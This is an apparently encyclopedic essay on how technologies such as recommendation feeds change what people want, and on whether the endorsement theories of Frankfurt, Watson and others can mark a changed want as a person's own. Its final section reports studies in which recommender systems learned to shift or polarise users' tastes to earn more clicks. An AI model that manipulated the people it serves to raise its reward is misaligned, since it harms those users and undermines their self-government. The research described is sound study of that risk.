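# Technology-Induced Preference Change and the Endorsement Account of Authentic Values

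## What it means for technology to change what someone wants

Technology-induced preference change occurs when using a technology, such as a recommendation feed, a public score or an AI assistant, changes what a person wants. It matters to economists and designers of AI systems because both have usually taken people's wants as given and asked how to satisfy them. It matters to philosophers because a person seems not to govern her own life when she lives by values that somebody else has planted in her. The endorsement account, one proposal for distinguishing a person's own values from planted ones, holds that a value is authentically hers when she approves, from her own point of view, of being moved by it.

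In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe how someone who half-liked a band on Friday may be a devoted fan by Sunday, after a weekend of following YouTube's recommendations. They don't measure this effect, but most people will be familiar with something like it. When the service plays her more of the band on Monday, it is giving her what she wants, but she wants it partly because of the service's earlier suggestions.

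### A violinist in three versions

Suppose a violinist has wanted to play well since childhood and practises most evenings. She starts posting short clips on a video platform, at first to show a friend a passage she has been working on. The platform displays how many people watched each clip, how long they watched and how many followed her afterwards. A year later, she wants large audiences. She picks pieces that keep viewers watching through the first few seconds, and a week of falling numbers spoils her mood even when she has played well.

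Suppose the violinist is regretful and wishes she did not care about the numbers. She checks them before breakfast, is annoyed with herself for checking, and would gladly take a pill that removed her interest in them.

The glad violinist wants large audiences just as much and checks just as often, but she is pleased with the change. She thinks that music is for listeners and that she spent years hiding in the practice room.

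The steered violinist tells the same story about herself just as sincerely, but her platform's software tried out many messages and charts on her and kept those after which she posted more. The messages it kept were full of praise for the lives she had touched, and without them she would have come to see the numbers as a nuisance. The feedback produced both her wish for an audience and her gladness. Nobody at the company need have intended this, since a program that selects for more posting can have this effect through trial and error.

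A first-order desire is a desire for something other than one's own desires, such as a larger audience. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as the regretful violinist's wish to stop caring about the numbers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built his theory of the will on this distinction.

### Behaviour, beliefs, preferences and values

All three women post far more than they did a year ago, but behaviour can change without any change in what a person wants. Suppose the platform had started putting each new recording online unless the user unticked a box, and the violinist never noticed the box. She would post three times as many clips, but if a friend asked whether she would rather have an audience or play a slow movement cleanly, she would give the same answer as always.

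People who redesign such settings for a living often defend their work by saying that it influences what people do but leaves every option open. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, think this defence is too hasty, because behaviour and preference influence each other. A person often does a thing first and comes to prefer it later. The violinist whose clips went online by default may read the comments, enjoy them and start filming on purpose. The default would then have caused a change of preference, even though it was not one itself.

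Behaviour can change in this way while preference stays the same only if a preference is more than a pattern of choices. A preference is a disposition to favour one option over another, and it may be a passing taste or a lasting concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without mentioning the mind. The entry itself treats a preference as a person's own evaluation of one thing against another. If leaving a box ticked counts as choosing, Samuelson's definition implies that the unnoticed setting changed what the violinist prefers, which seems wrong. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), give a more general reason to treat preferences as mental, which is that people use them to explain choices. Saying that someone went to the recital because she prefers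 Bach to television would explain nothing if "preference" were just another word for the choice.

Some preferences change only because a belief about means has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a choice between two lottery tickets. A person with no reason to favour either will want the left one once she learns that it has won, but she still wants what she wanted before, a winning ticket. Similarly, the violinist might hear that a chamber group she admires finds new members online. She would then want viewers as a way to find better colleagues, and she would stop wanting them if the rumour proved false.

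The version of decision theory that Leonard Savage developed puts the point in arithmetic. A person takes the utility of each possible outcome (a number for how much she wants it), multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Say that an evening of practice is worth 0 to the violinist, and an evening of filming is worth 16 if it leads to an invitation and −4 if it does not. With the chance of an invitation at one in ten, filming comes to

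0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2,

and she practises. If the rumour raises the chance to four in ten, filming comes to

0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × (−4) = 4,

and she films. Only the probability has moved. Now put it back to one in ten, and suppose instead that she has come to want viewers for their own sake, which adds 5 to both outcomes of filming. The sum is

0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 1 = 3,

and again she films. The figures are invented, but the pattern is general: a new belief and a new want can put her in front of the camera on the same evening.

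A basic preference change is a change in what someone wants for its own sake, not merely in her beliefs about how to get it. Strohmaier and Messerli call such a change "fundamental". Coming to want viewers for their own sake is an example. A rough test is to keep asking the person why she wants something. The violinist who believes the rumour can trace her desire for viewers back to playing with better musicians. The glad violinist may have no further reason to give after "I just want people to hear me".

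The test needs some care because information can also cause a basic change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone she loved and loses her taste for company. The letter changed what she wanted without teaching her that company was a poor means to some further end. Similarly, learning that forty thousand people watched a clip may give the violinist a new desire for an audience without showing her a new way to get anything she wanted before. If she wants the audience both for her career and for its own sake, what matters is whether she would still want it without the career reasons.

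Some economists have doubted that basic preferences change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes could account for apparent exceptions, including addiction and fashion. On their account, people who stop wearing last decade's jackets have always wanted social distinction, and the jackets no longer provide it. A follower of Stigler and Becker would say that the violinist always wanted recognition and that the platform made it easier to get. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a stable-preference model can fit a change without being the right explanation, since many incompatible models can fit the same data. The reply seems fair. If she had always wanted recognition, there ought to be some earlier sign of it, such as playing more eagerly for a full hall than for an empty one. Without such signs, the only reason to posit a hidden constant taste is to save the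 theory. Even if Stigler and Becker were right about her, the violinist who regrets the change would still be in conflict with something in herself.

A change in values is more than a basic preference change. A value is a lasting concern that guides a person's judgments and choices across many situations. If the violinist comes to like the sound of gut strings for its own sake, the change is basic, but very little else in her life depends on it. Her interest in audiences becomes a value when it shapes which pieces she learns, which colleagues she admires and what she praises in a pupil. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, adds a sign that a person can easily recognise in herself, which is that her self-esteem depends on how well she thinks she is living by her values. A year ago the violinist thought less of herself after a sloppy performance, whereas now she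 does so when nobody watches one of her clips.

Writers on the subject define values at different levels of abstraction. Kanwal and Tran sort what people want into layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity, and values, meaning abstract orientations such as security, achievement and benevolence that recur across cultures. On that scheme, the violinist may have valued achievement throughout, while her idea of what counts as achievement changed. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) draw a more practical view from the philosopher John Dewey. They treat values as tools for evaluating things, which people carry over from earlier experience and to some extent share. On this view, her values have changed if she now judges each new performance by a different standard than before. Whether her values have changed therefore depends partly on how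 abstractly one describes them. Copp's description fits the violinist best because it stays close to what a particular person cares about and is proud of.

### Why outside influence is not enough to disqualify a value

The musician's wish for an audience came from a platform, but that alone does not make it inauthentic. Her wish to play well also had outside causes. Perhaps her father played records at supper, a teacher was hard to please, and she read a biography of a great soloist at fourteen. If an outside cause were enough to make a value inauthentic, both wishes would be inauthentic, as would every other value anyone holds, and the word "authentic" would no longer distinguish some values from others.

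The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) also concedes at the outset that everything people do is a response to past and present circumstances they did not control. An account of self-government therefore has to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree on the standard examples of undermining influences, brainwashing and addiction, but not on what exactly is wrong with them.

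Copp goes further and argues that people need social influence to have values at all. To value friendship, for example, a person must have the concept, have a settled policy of making and keeping friends, and think better or worse of herself according to how she treats them. He doubts that someone who had never lived in a society, with no shared norms or examples of how to live, would have any of these. He offers this as a generalisation that allows for exceptions. It is at least as plausible for the violin as for friendship, since nobody could care about playing Bach well unless many others had cared about it before her.

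Some influence is still harmful. Copp imagines Mr Lonely, an unhappy man without religious convictions. A cult befriends him, and he gradually adopts its values. If the members pressure him to conform by hinting that they might withdraw their friendship, their manipulation compromises his autonomy. If nobody manipulates him but he drifts into the new values without noticing or deciding anything, Copp still considers him less than fully autonomous during the change, because he was capable of understanding and resisting it. But if Mr Lonely notices the change, judges that the group offers the belonging he already values, and lets the change continue, Copp thinks he need not have lost any autonomy.

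A young child can neither follow nor resist her upbringing, but Copp argues that it doesn't take away her autonomy, because she is not yet a self-governing agent whom it could override. He compares her to a robot whose builders install values before they switch it on, and which might well go on to govern itself by those values.

This defence covers the violinist's childhood love of playing but not the change the platform caused, because she was an adult with settled values when she posted her first clip. In that respect she resembles Mr Lonely. By Copp's standard, it matters whether she foresaw the change and used her own judgment in letting it happen, and her being glad now does not settle that. She might have foreseen that posting would make her care about audiences and decided that this would be good for her, or she might have changed over a year without noticing and approved of the result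 afterwards.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) suggests a less demanding standard, which is whether a person feels deeply alienated from some part of herself and cannot change it. People cannot step back from everything that formed them, such as their native language or the culture they grew up in, and it would be odd to call them unfree for that. The regretful violinist may well be alienated in this way. The glad violinist is not, but neither is the steered violinist, who is entirely comfortable with how the platform's feedback changed her.

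### Two questions

On some accounts, whether a changed want is a person's own depends only on how she now regards it. These accounts separate the regretful violinist from the other two. On others, it depends on how she came to have the want, and these may separate the glad violinist from the steered one. The choice between them matters in practice wherever people treat getting what one wants as a measure of how well one's life is going. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not equivalent to the flourishing that goes with an informed commitment, which a person endorses on reflection and can still revise. It also warns that an AI system acting on someone's behalf might faithfully pursue her stated goal while she gradually loses the capacity to rethink it.

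Viewing figures and posting records cannot show which kind of change has taken place, since all three violinists film on the same evenings. Interviews can help identify the regretful violinist, who will say that she wishes she cared less. They cannot distinguish the other two, because the steered violinist would sincerely give the same answers as the third.

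## How endorsement is supposed to mark a want as one's own

The regretful violinist wishes she did not care about her viewing figures. On the endorsement account, that wish is why her interest in the figures is not truly her own. This can sound odd because the interest is nobody else's, but a spasm in a man's arm is nobody else's either, and nobody would say that he moved his arm. In a passage quoted by the philosopher Scanlon, Harry Frankfurt argues that some of what goes on in a person's mind also merely happens to him, and that he is as passive towards it as he is towards a spasm.

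### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

The best-known attempt to draw this line is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). It begins with first-order desires. People have many of these at once. One evening the violinist may want to practise, to film a clip and to go to bed. Frankfurt uses "will" to mean only the desire that moves a person to act, or would if she acted. If the violinist films, her will was the desire to film, even if she had firmly intended to practise.

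Frankfurt divides second-order desires into two kinds. He imagines a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what their craving was like. The physician wants to feel a desire for the drug but not to take it, and he might sensibly put it out of reach before the desire arrives. He wants an extra desire, but he doesn't want his will to change.

The other kind is a second-order volition, a desire that a particular first-order desire move one to act. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Unlike the physician, he must already have that desire, since a desire he lacked could not move him. He gets what he wants only if that desire determines what he does when he sits down at his desk.

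Frankfurt thinks that second-order volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature without them a wanton, and counts animals, very young children and perhaps some adults as wantons. A wanton may be good at working out how to get what it wants, but it never cares which of its desires prevails. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare object that this is a bit stipulative, since most people would still call an adult without such volitions a person. This is a fair point about the word "person", but the distinction is useful whatever one calls the two groups.

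Frankfurt allows that someone may form a second-order volition capriciously, or for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. It also doesn't have to involve effort or even thought. Some people who want to be kind are kind without trying, while others find themselves being nasty.

### Three addicts and two violinists

Frankfurt illustrates the theory with drug addicts who cannot resist their craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should be the one that moves him to act, but it never is. Frankfurt accepts that both desires are in a literal sense the addict's own. But by taking sides, the addict has made the desire to refrain more truly his and has withdrawn himself from the desire for the drug. He can therefore meaningfully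 say that a force other than his own makes him take it. His will is not free, because it is not the will he wants.

The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, but he has no preference about which should win. He may spend the morning working out where to buy the drug without ever asking whether he wants to be someone who buys it. Frankfurt argues that his will is not free either, though for a different reason. On this theory, freedom of the will is the freedom to have the will one wants, and the wanton doesn't want any particular will.

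The willing addict wants to take the drug and wants that desire to move him. According to the Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, Frankfurt holds that the addict's will is not free, because he would act on the craving whatever he thought of it. Yet he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will", because he is doing what he wants from a desire he wants to act on. Frankfurt also holds that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

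Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, finds this verdict unclear. He asks how someone can act of his own free will when his will is not free, and answers by separating two ideas that Frankfurt's paper treats as one: having the will one wants while being able to have had a different one, and simply having the will one wants. The willing addict has only the second. Rostbøll thinks an account of freedom ought to show why addiction is an obstacle to freedom, and that the second idea fails to show this. His objection seems right about freedom, but whether the desire is the addict's own may be a separate question, since a person can be unable to give up something she regards as the best part of herself, such as her love for her children.

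The regretful violinist closely resembles the unwilling addict. She wants both to check the numbers before breakfast and to leave the phone alone, and she would like to act on the second desire. On Frankfurt's theory, the desire to check the numbers is hers only in the literal sense. The glad violinist wants an audience and is happy to let that want determine how she spends her evenings, so the want is her own. She has never tried to stop filming and perhaps could not. If she could not, her will would not be free, but she would still film of her own free will.

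A third musician might check her figures whenever the urge was strong enough, without ever having asked herself whether she liked being someone who did. She would be what Frankfurt calls a wanton with respect to the figures. He allows that ordinary adults sometimes act wantonly, and much of what people do on their phones is probably wanton in this sense. Her interest in the figures would not be alien to her, but she would not have made it her own either.

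Frankfurt says that the unwilling addict "identifies" with one of his desires, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral philosophy points out that this word can mean two things. A person may identify with a trait by acknowledging that she has it or by approving of it. This ambiguity is a difficulty even before anyone asks where higher-order desires get their authority. Acknowledgement is too weak to mark a want as one's own, since even the regretful violinist acknowledges hers when she admits to a friend that she checks every morning. But people also have plenty of traits that they do not fully approve of and that are still recognisably theirs, as when a man dislikes his own stubbornness. Approval may therefore be better evidence that a want is one's own than disapproval is that it is not.

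### The regress

Suppose that the regretful violinist's wish to stop caring about audiences comes from a teacher who despised popular musicians, and whose voice she hears whenever she opens the app. It is not obvious why this wish should count as her point of view while her interest in audiences counts as foreign to her. If she also approves of the wish, that approval is a third-order desire, and one could ask the same question about it, then about a fourth-order desire, and so on without end.

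In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected by asking whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order volitions, not caring which of them wins. These volitions are themselves only desires. If two first-order desires conflict, adding a second-order desire to one side increases the number of desires in the conflict, but doesn't yet explain why the added desire should have a special status.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem. He conceded that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, and that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from climbing it forever. But he thought that a person could stop without stopping arbitrarily. When someone commits himself decisively to one of his desires, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If the man who wants to concentrate on his work is asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer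 that the question does not arise. Watson objected that if a decisive commitment only means refusing to go any higher, the refusal is arbitrary, and that if it means something more, the commitment explains why the desire is the person's own and the orders of desire do not.

Frankfurt returned to the problem in later papers, which Rostbøll reconstructs. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* he compared committing oneself to a desire with accepting the answer to a sum. A person can keep checking the sum, but stopping is not arbitrary if he believes without reservation that any further accurate check would give the same result. Frankfurt thought that a person could similarly stop at a desire about which he had no conflict or doubt, and that deciding for it made it fully his own.

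The comparison helps only partly, because a sum has a right answer and the man is confident about that answer. When the violinist stops asking whether she wants to be moved by her love of Bach, it is harder to say what further reflection would confirm, unless there is already some fact about what she really wants. The appeal to decisions has another weakness, for which Rostbøll cites the philosopher Michael Bratman. People sometimes make decisions they do not identify with. A woman may decide late at night to delete her account and feel the next morning as if somebody else had done it.

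In *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt moved away from decisions and held that a person is wholehearted when her higher-order desires do not conflict and she is satisfied with them. Being satisfied means having no interest in making changes, which requires no further judgment or desire. A satisfied person might even know that her condition could be better without her giving anything up, and not care. This stops the regress because satisfaction adds no further act of approval whose own standing could be questioned.

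Rostbøll replies that the satisfied person now looks a lot like a wanton, who also does not care. Frankfurt had tried to prevent this by requiring that the person's lack of any urge to change come from understanding and evaluating her own state. But Rostbøll argues that if she has evaluated her state, she has taken a stance towards it, and the regress can start again. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters similarly concludes that Frankfurt's replies do stop the regress but don't give sufficient grounds for personhood.

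The satisfied person still differs from the wanton, because the glad violinist wants her love of an audience to move her and the wanton has no such wish. But she is as passive about her highest-order desires as the wanton is about his first-order ones. Someone may also have no interest in changing because she is exhausted or depressed, and it would be strange to treat that as a sign that her desires had become more her own. Satisfaction shows that there is no opposition within the person, but it does not explain why the desires she is satisfied with should have authority.

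### What else endorsement might be

Other philosophers agree that a want is one's own when it fits one's point of view, but they do not locate that point of view in higher-order desires. Watson finds it in a person's judgments about what is worth doing. As he uses the word, to value something is to think it good, and people can want things they do not think good at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face while seeing no value in doing so, not even value that other considerations outweigh.

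Watson explains the difference with the decision model used in the previous section to compare practising and filming. On a view he associates with Hume, reason takes the utilities as given and calculates what to do, while on a view he takes from Plato, reason also judges what the outcomes are worth. Suppose the chance of an invitation is one in ten and the regretful violinist sees no value in having viewers. She judges an evening's filming to be worth −2, less than the 0 she gives practising, but her craving for viewers raises the pull of filming to 3, and she films. Watson calls the considerations that produce her judgments her valuational system, and those that move her to act her motivational system. He thinks a person acts freely to the extent that what determines her judgments also determines what she does.

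This theory has an answer to the regress. Someone can reject a value only from the standpoint of other values she still holds, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. Watson also thinks his picture is truer to how people deliberate. The violinist usually begins by asking whether to learn the slow movement, not which of her desires should win. If she judges that it is worth learning, she will naturally want the desire to learn it to prevail, so the second-order volition follows from the judgment.

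Watson says that not everything that sounds like a value judgment is one. A man may feel guilty at the thought of divorce only because of how he grew up, while seeing no justification for staying married. His aversion is no more a value of his than a craving would be. Likewise, if the violinist no longer believes what her teacher taught her about popular musicians, the voice she hears is just something she has to put up with. Watson identifies a person's values with what she would articulate "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", which already involves some idealised reflection.

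But people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace what they do not judge best, as Watson himself came to accept in a 1987 paper. A father may wholeheartedly spend his savings on his daughter's failing bakery even though he thinks the money would do more good elsewhere, and he may not feel that an alien force has taken hold of him.

Bratman proposes that a person's point of view lies in her long-term plans and policies, especially her policies about which desires to count as reasons when she decides what to do. The violinist might have a policy of not letting viewing figures bear on her choice of pieces. A person can adopt such a policy without judging that it is best. The violinist can settle on chamber music while thinking that a solo career would have been just as good, and the father can have a policy of putting his daughter first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry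 on personal autonomy, one reason to think plans have this authority is that they help to make someone a single agent over time instead of a sequence of mental states. The weakness is that a policy can outlast a person's commitment to it. People keep up subscriptions, diets and even careers that they settled on years ago, and a desire that conflicts with the policy may be closer to what they now care about.

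That suggests looking at caring itself, as Frankfurt did in his later work. Frankfurt (2005) says that two features of human nature, reason and love, allow people to take themselves seriously, and that both motivate and constrain what they do. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that caring is a stable pattern of emotions. Someone who cares about a friend is afraid when the friend is ill and pleased when he recovers, but need not have any opinion about these feelings. On her account, young children and people with dementia can have concerns that are truly their own, which is hard to allow on a theory that requires reflection.

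But an account of this kind has an awkward implication for the regretful violinist. A week of falling numbers spoils her mood, and a good week presumably lifts it. If caring is a stable pattern of such emotions, then she cares about the numbers, and the interest she would pay to be rid of is her own after all. One could reply that her annoyance with herself is also an emotion and shows she cares more about something else. That may be so, but the verdict then depends on how strong her feelings are. In *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, Rousse makes a related objection to Frankfurt, who traced people's love of living to a biological instinct for self-preservation. Rousse argues that this puts facts about what people happen to care about ahead of questions about how they ought to live.

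Gerald Dworkin asks for less than any of these. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) he describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them. This avoids a strange consequence of the other theories. If autonomy were harmony between higher and lower desires, the unwilling addict could become autonomous by giving up the struggle and learning to love his addiction. On Dworkin's view, giving up would not make him more autonomous. But a general capacity doesn't distinguish one want from another. The regretful violinist and the glad one have both reflected, and may be equally good at it, so something else must explain why the wish for an audience belongs to only one of them.

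Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, by contrast, give reflection no special authority. They are mainly interested in praise and blame, and they argue that an action reflects more fully on a person when the attitudes behind it are better integrated with the rest of her personality. A well-integrated attitude is deep and does not conflict with other deep attitudes. Their well-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a runaway slave, but finds that he can't. Huck accepts slavery as a matter of conscience, but his decency towards Jim seems to belong to him at least as much as the lessons he learned about property. Theories that give priority to a person's considered judgment have difficulty explaining why.

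On this account, ownership is a matter of degree. The regretful violinist's interest in numbers is poorly integrated, since it conflicts with what she has loved since childhood, but it would be more her own the more it became part of her friendships and teaching, even if she still disapproved of it. The account fits the stubborn man and his family rather well, but it loses the special authority of a person's own judgment about herself, which was much of the appeal of talking about endorsement. A woman who has spent twenty years resisting a deeply rooted contempt for other people has some claim to say that the resistance is who she is.

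None of these theories gives the best answer in every case. They give the same answer about the glad violinist as long as her judgment, plans and feelings all favour an audience, but different answers about the regretful one because hers conflict. In practice, it may be more informative to identify which of the three oppose the change than to look for a single attitude that settles the matter.

### Why the theories look at the present

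Most of these theories assess a want by its relation to other things in the person's mind now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry describes strict versions of the view as "doubly internalist". On these versions, it doesn't matter how the person came to have the endorsing attitudes or whether those attitudes are reasonable or well informed. Bratman's policies and Jaworska's cares extend over time, so a passing mood is not enough, but neither account depends on what first produced them. Gerald Dworkin is a partial exception because he also requires that manipulation not have distorted the person's reflection. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of endorsement needs such a historical condition, and their dispute depends on how to judge cases like the steered violinist.

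Ignoring the past appeals to compatibilists, who believe that people can act freely even if everything they do has causes that stretch back before their birth. Isaiah Berlin had asked how a believer in determinism could hold ordinary people responsible while excusing kleptomaniacs, given that the behaviour of both has causes. Watson answers that the kleptomaniac's problem is that her desire to steal operates more or less independently of what she judges worth doing, not that it has causes. An ordinary thief, by contrast, may take a wallet because he thinks it worth the risk. This difference in how their minds are arranged would remain whether or not determinism were true.

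Liberals have a different reason to like these theories. If a life had to be good to count as someone's own, somebody would have to decide which lives are good, and people who chose badly by that standard would lose their claim to run their own affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry notes that autonomy is supposed to protect people against paternalism, meaning interference with a person for her own good. If all that matters is whether she endorses her values, ascetics and gamblers both have that protection. A critic may be right that playing for a large audience is shallow, but he can't conclude from this that the glad violinist's wish for one is not her own.

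Some philosophers think this is too permissive. They hold that a person who lives under somebody else's command is not autonomous, even if she chose that life freely and without manipulation. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience would be an example. The Encyclopedia's entry records the worry that this view would reserve autonomy for ways of life approved from a particular political or theoretical standpoint. It also records the reply that a theory may build in some values as long as reasonable people with different outlooks could all accept them. The nun is a hard case for both sides, but there is good reason to ask her what she thinks of her vow before deciding that it isn't her own.

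### Endorsement and a better life

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) used endorsement to make a different claim. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) he argued that nothing can make a person's life better unless she endorses it. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint. If the state forces an unbeliever to attend church and she still thinks worship is pointless, then on Dworkin's view attending does not make her life better, even if worship is in fact good. The constraint gives liberals an argument against paternalism that does not depend on doubt about which ways of life are good.

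Frankfurt's theory is about whether a desire is a person's own, not whether it is good for her. On that theory, the willing addict's craving is his own, though it may be ruining his life. Dworkin's endorsement constraint doesn't imply that whatever a person endorses is good for her either, since he made endorsement necessary for an improvement but not sufficient. If Frankfurt is right, the glad violinist's wish for an audience is hers because she endorses it, but it doesn't follow that the past year has gone well for her. She could still be neglecting a gift that would have made her happier.

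The constraint itself faces a simple objection. A man who thinks friendship is for the weak might still have two loyal friends, who sit with him when he is ill and make him laugh, and he might put up with them without ever changing his mind. His life seems better than it would have been without them, though it would no doubt be better still if he valued what he had. This suggests that endorsement adds to the worth of a good thing, but that the thing can be worth something without it. Dworkin considered this weaker view and rejected it because he thought it could not explain how a good life is good for the person living it. But the friendships seem to be good for this man because he is the one his friends sit with and make laugh.

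## How recommendation feeds change wants, including ones people disown

The violinist's platform records what she does, such as which clips she opens, how long she watches and what she shares, but not whether she endorses her interest in audiences. Its software uses these records to choose what she sees next. Usually she sees more of what she already likes. But what she sees can also change what she likes, and the platform then treats her new behaviour as evidence of her taste.

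### From a click to a changed taste

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) draws on Thorburn, Bengani and Stray's description of how social media platforms choose what to show in their feeds. The platform first removes posts that break its rules. From the millions that remain, software picks about five hundred that the user might care about, scores them and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It may then rearrange the list, for example to keep a single creator from filling the whole screen.

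The score is mostly a forecast of what she will do. In a simplified version, with P standing for a probability, it is

value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait).

Suppose the choice is between a masterclass on a slow movement and a clip in which a young cellist explains how she reached a million viewers. The violinist has a 30% chance of liking the masterclass, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it, and on average she would watch half a minute. The masterclass scores

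0.30 + 3 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.46.

For the cellist's clip, the chances are 20%, 10% and 5%, the expected viewing time is 0.8 minutes, and there is a 10% chance that the clip is clickbait. It scores

0.20 + 3 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.10 = 3.20.

The feed shows the cellist first, although the violinist is more likely to press "like" on the masterclass. I invented these figures, but the weights explain how a feed can favour what holds someone's attention over what she would pick out as good.

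The forecasts rely on other people's behaviour as well as hers. Brown cites Arvind Narayanan, who says that most social media recommenders estimate how users like the current one engaged with posts like the one being considered. If musicians who watch masterclasses also tend to watch the cellist, the violinist may see the cellist before she has shown any interest in fame.

It is harder to say what watching the clip then does to her. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, use a simple rule that treats a taste as a weighted average. Place the violinist on a scale from −1, where she wants to play only for herself, to +1, where she wants the largest audience she can get. If she watches what the platform recommends, then

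new taste = α × original taste + β × present taste + (1 − α − β) × recommended item.

The weights α and β represent how strongly her original and present tastes influence her. If she doesn't watch the recommended item, it has no weight, and α and β increase proportionally to add up to one.

Say that she starts at −0.5, that α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, and that the platform keeps recommending clips at +1. If she watches every time, the first three rounds are

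0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.10,

0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.22,

0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.244.

Most of the change comes in the first round. After that her taste shifts less and less, and it ends up near 0.25, halfway between her original taste and what the platform shows her.

In this model, the platform earns more when an item is closer to the user's current taste. The violinist's taste was 1.5 points away from the clips when she first saw one, and about 0.76 points away after three rounds. The platform's records therefore show the recommendation working better each time, and software that learns from those records will recommend the clips again. The records don't show whether a clip matched her existing taste or changed her taste to match it.

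The rule also implies that the change will wear off. If she stops watching after the third round, her taste falls to about −0.25, then to about −0.42, and continues toward −0.5. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify this by hedonic adaptation, people's tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change. But the return is an assumption of the model, and it seems more plausible after a passing enthusiasm than after a year in which someone has changed her repertoire and her friends.

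### Why it can pay to make people predictable

So far, the violinist has changed as a side effect of being shown clips she was likely to watch. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) explains how a system could come to produce such changes because they improve its results. If designers judge a system by how accurately it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, though the designers probably intend only the first.

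They call an incentive hidden when a program behaves as if it did not exist. They use a small game to show how a change in training can reveal such an incentive. In each round, the program either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always defects gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. If training counts only the current round, the program should defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did.

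Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score well, so cooperation spread. This happened often with large populations, even though each copy's training still counted only the present round and nobody had told the programs to plan ahead.

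A feed does the equivalent of cooperating when it gives up some accuracy now to make its users more predictable later. Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which putting an article at the top of the page always raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers returned more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner and changed readers' interests faster and further. It also changed the mix of readers faster, usually until only one type was left. The additional change appeared only in programs with an accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training, so even if a weak recommender leaves its users much as they were, a better one may not.

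Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a program whose stated goal was to collect clicks over a long series of recommendations. They say a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it has learned to make some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations couldn't affect what users want. This definition doesn't require that anyone intended the effect. The software that encouraged the steered violinist would meet a similar test if it would have settled on other messages in a world where messages couldn't change her.

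Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated users who each saw thirty political posts, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. They assumed, based loosely on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, that posts from the opposing side make people more likely to click on posts from their own. The program used Q-learning, a standard method of estimating by trial and error how much reward an action will eventually bring.

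The program showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the series, which revealed their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. For the second half, it returned to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't do this with centrists because it had no way to polarise them.

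A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts in place of seven left-wing ones loses about 7 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 2.1 clicks. If the right-wing posts raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 0.4 to, say, 0.7, the last fifteen posts bring an extra 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 clicks. A program that counted only the next click would never show him the right-wing posts.

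The program gained little by polarising users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the series and then stuck to whichever source had done best, and the total rewards were similar. A platform might therefore lose very little by leaving its users' opinions alone. But when the researchers repeated the training, the program kept learning the polarising strategy, so a designer could not count on it to find the harmless one.

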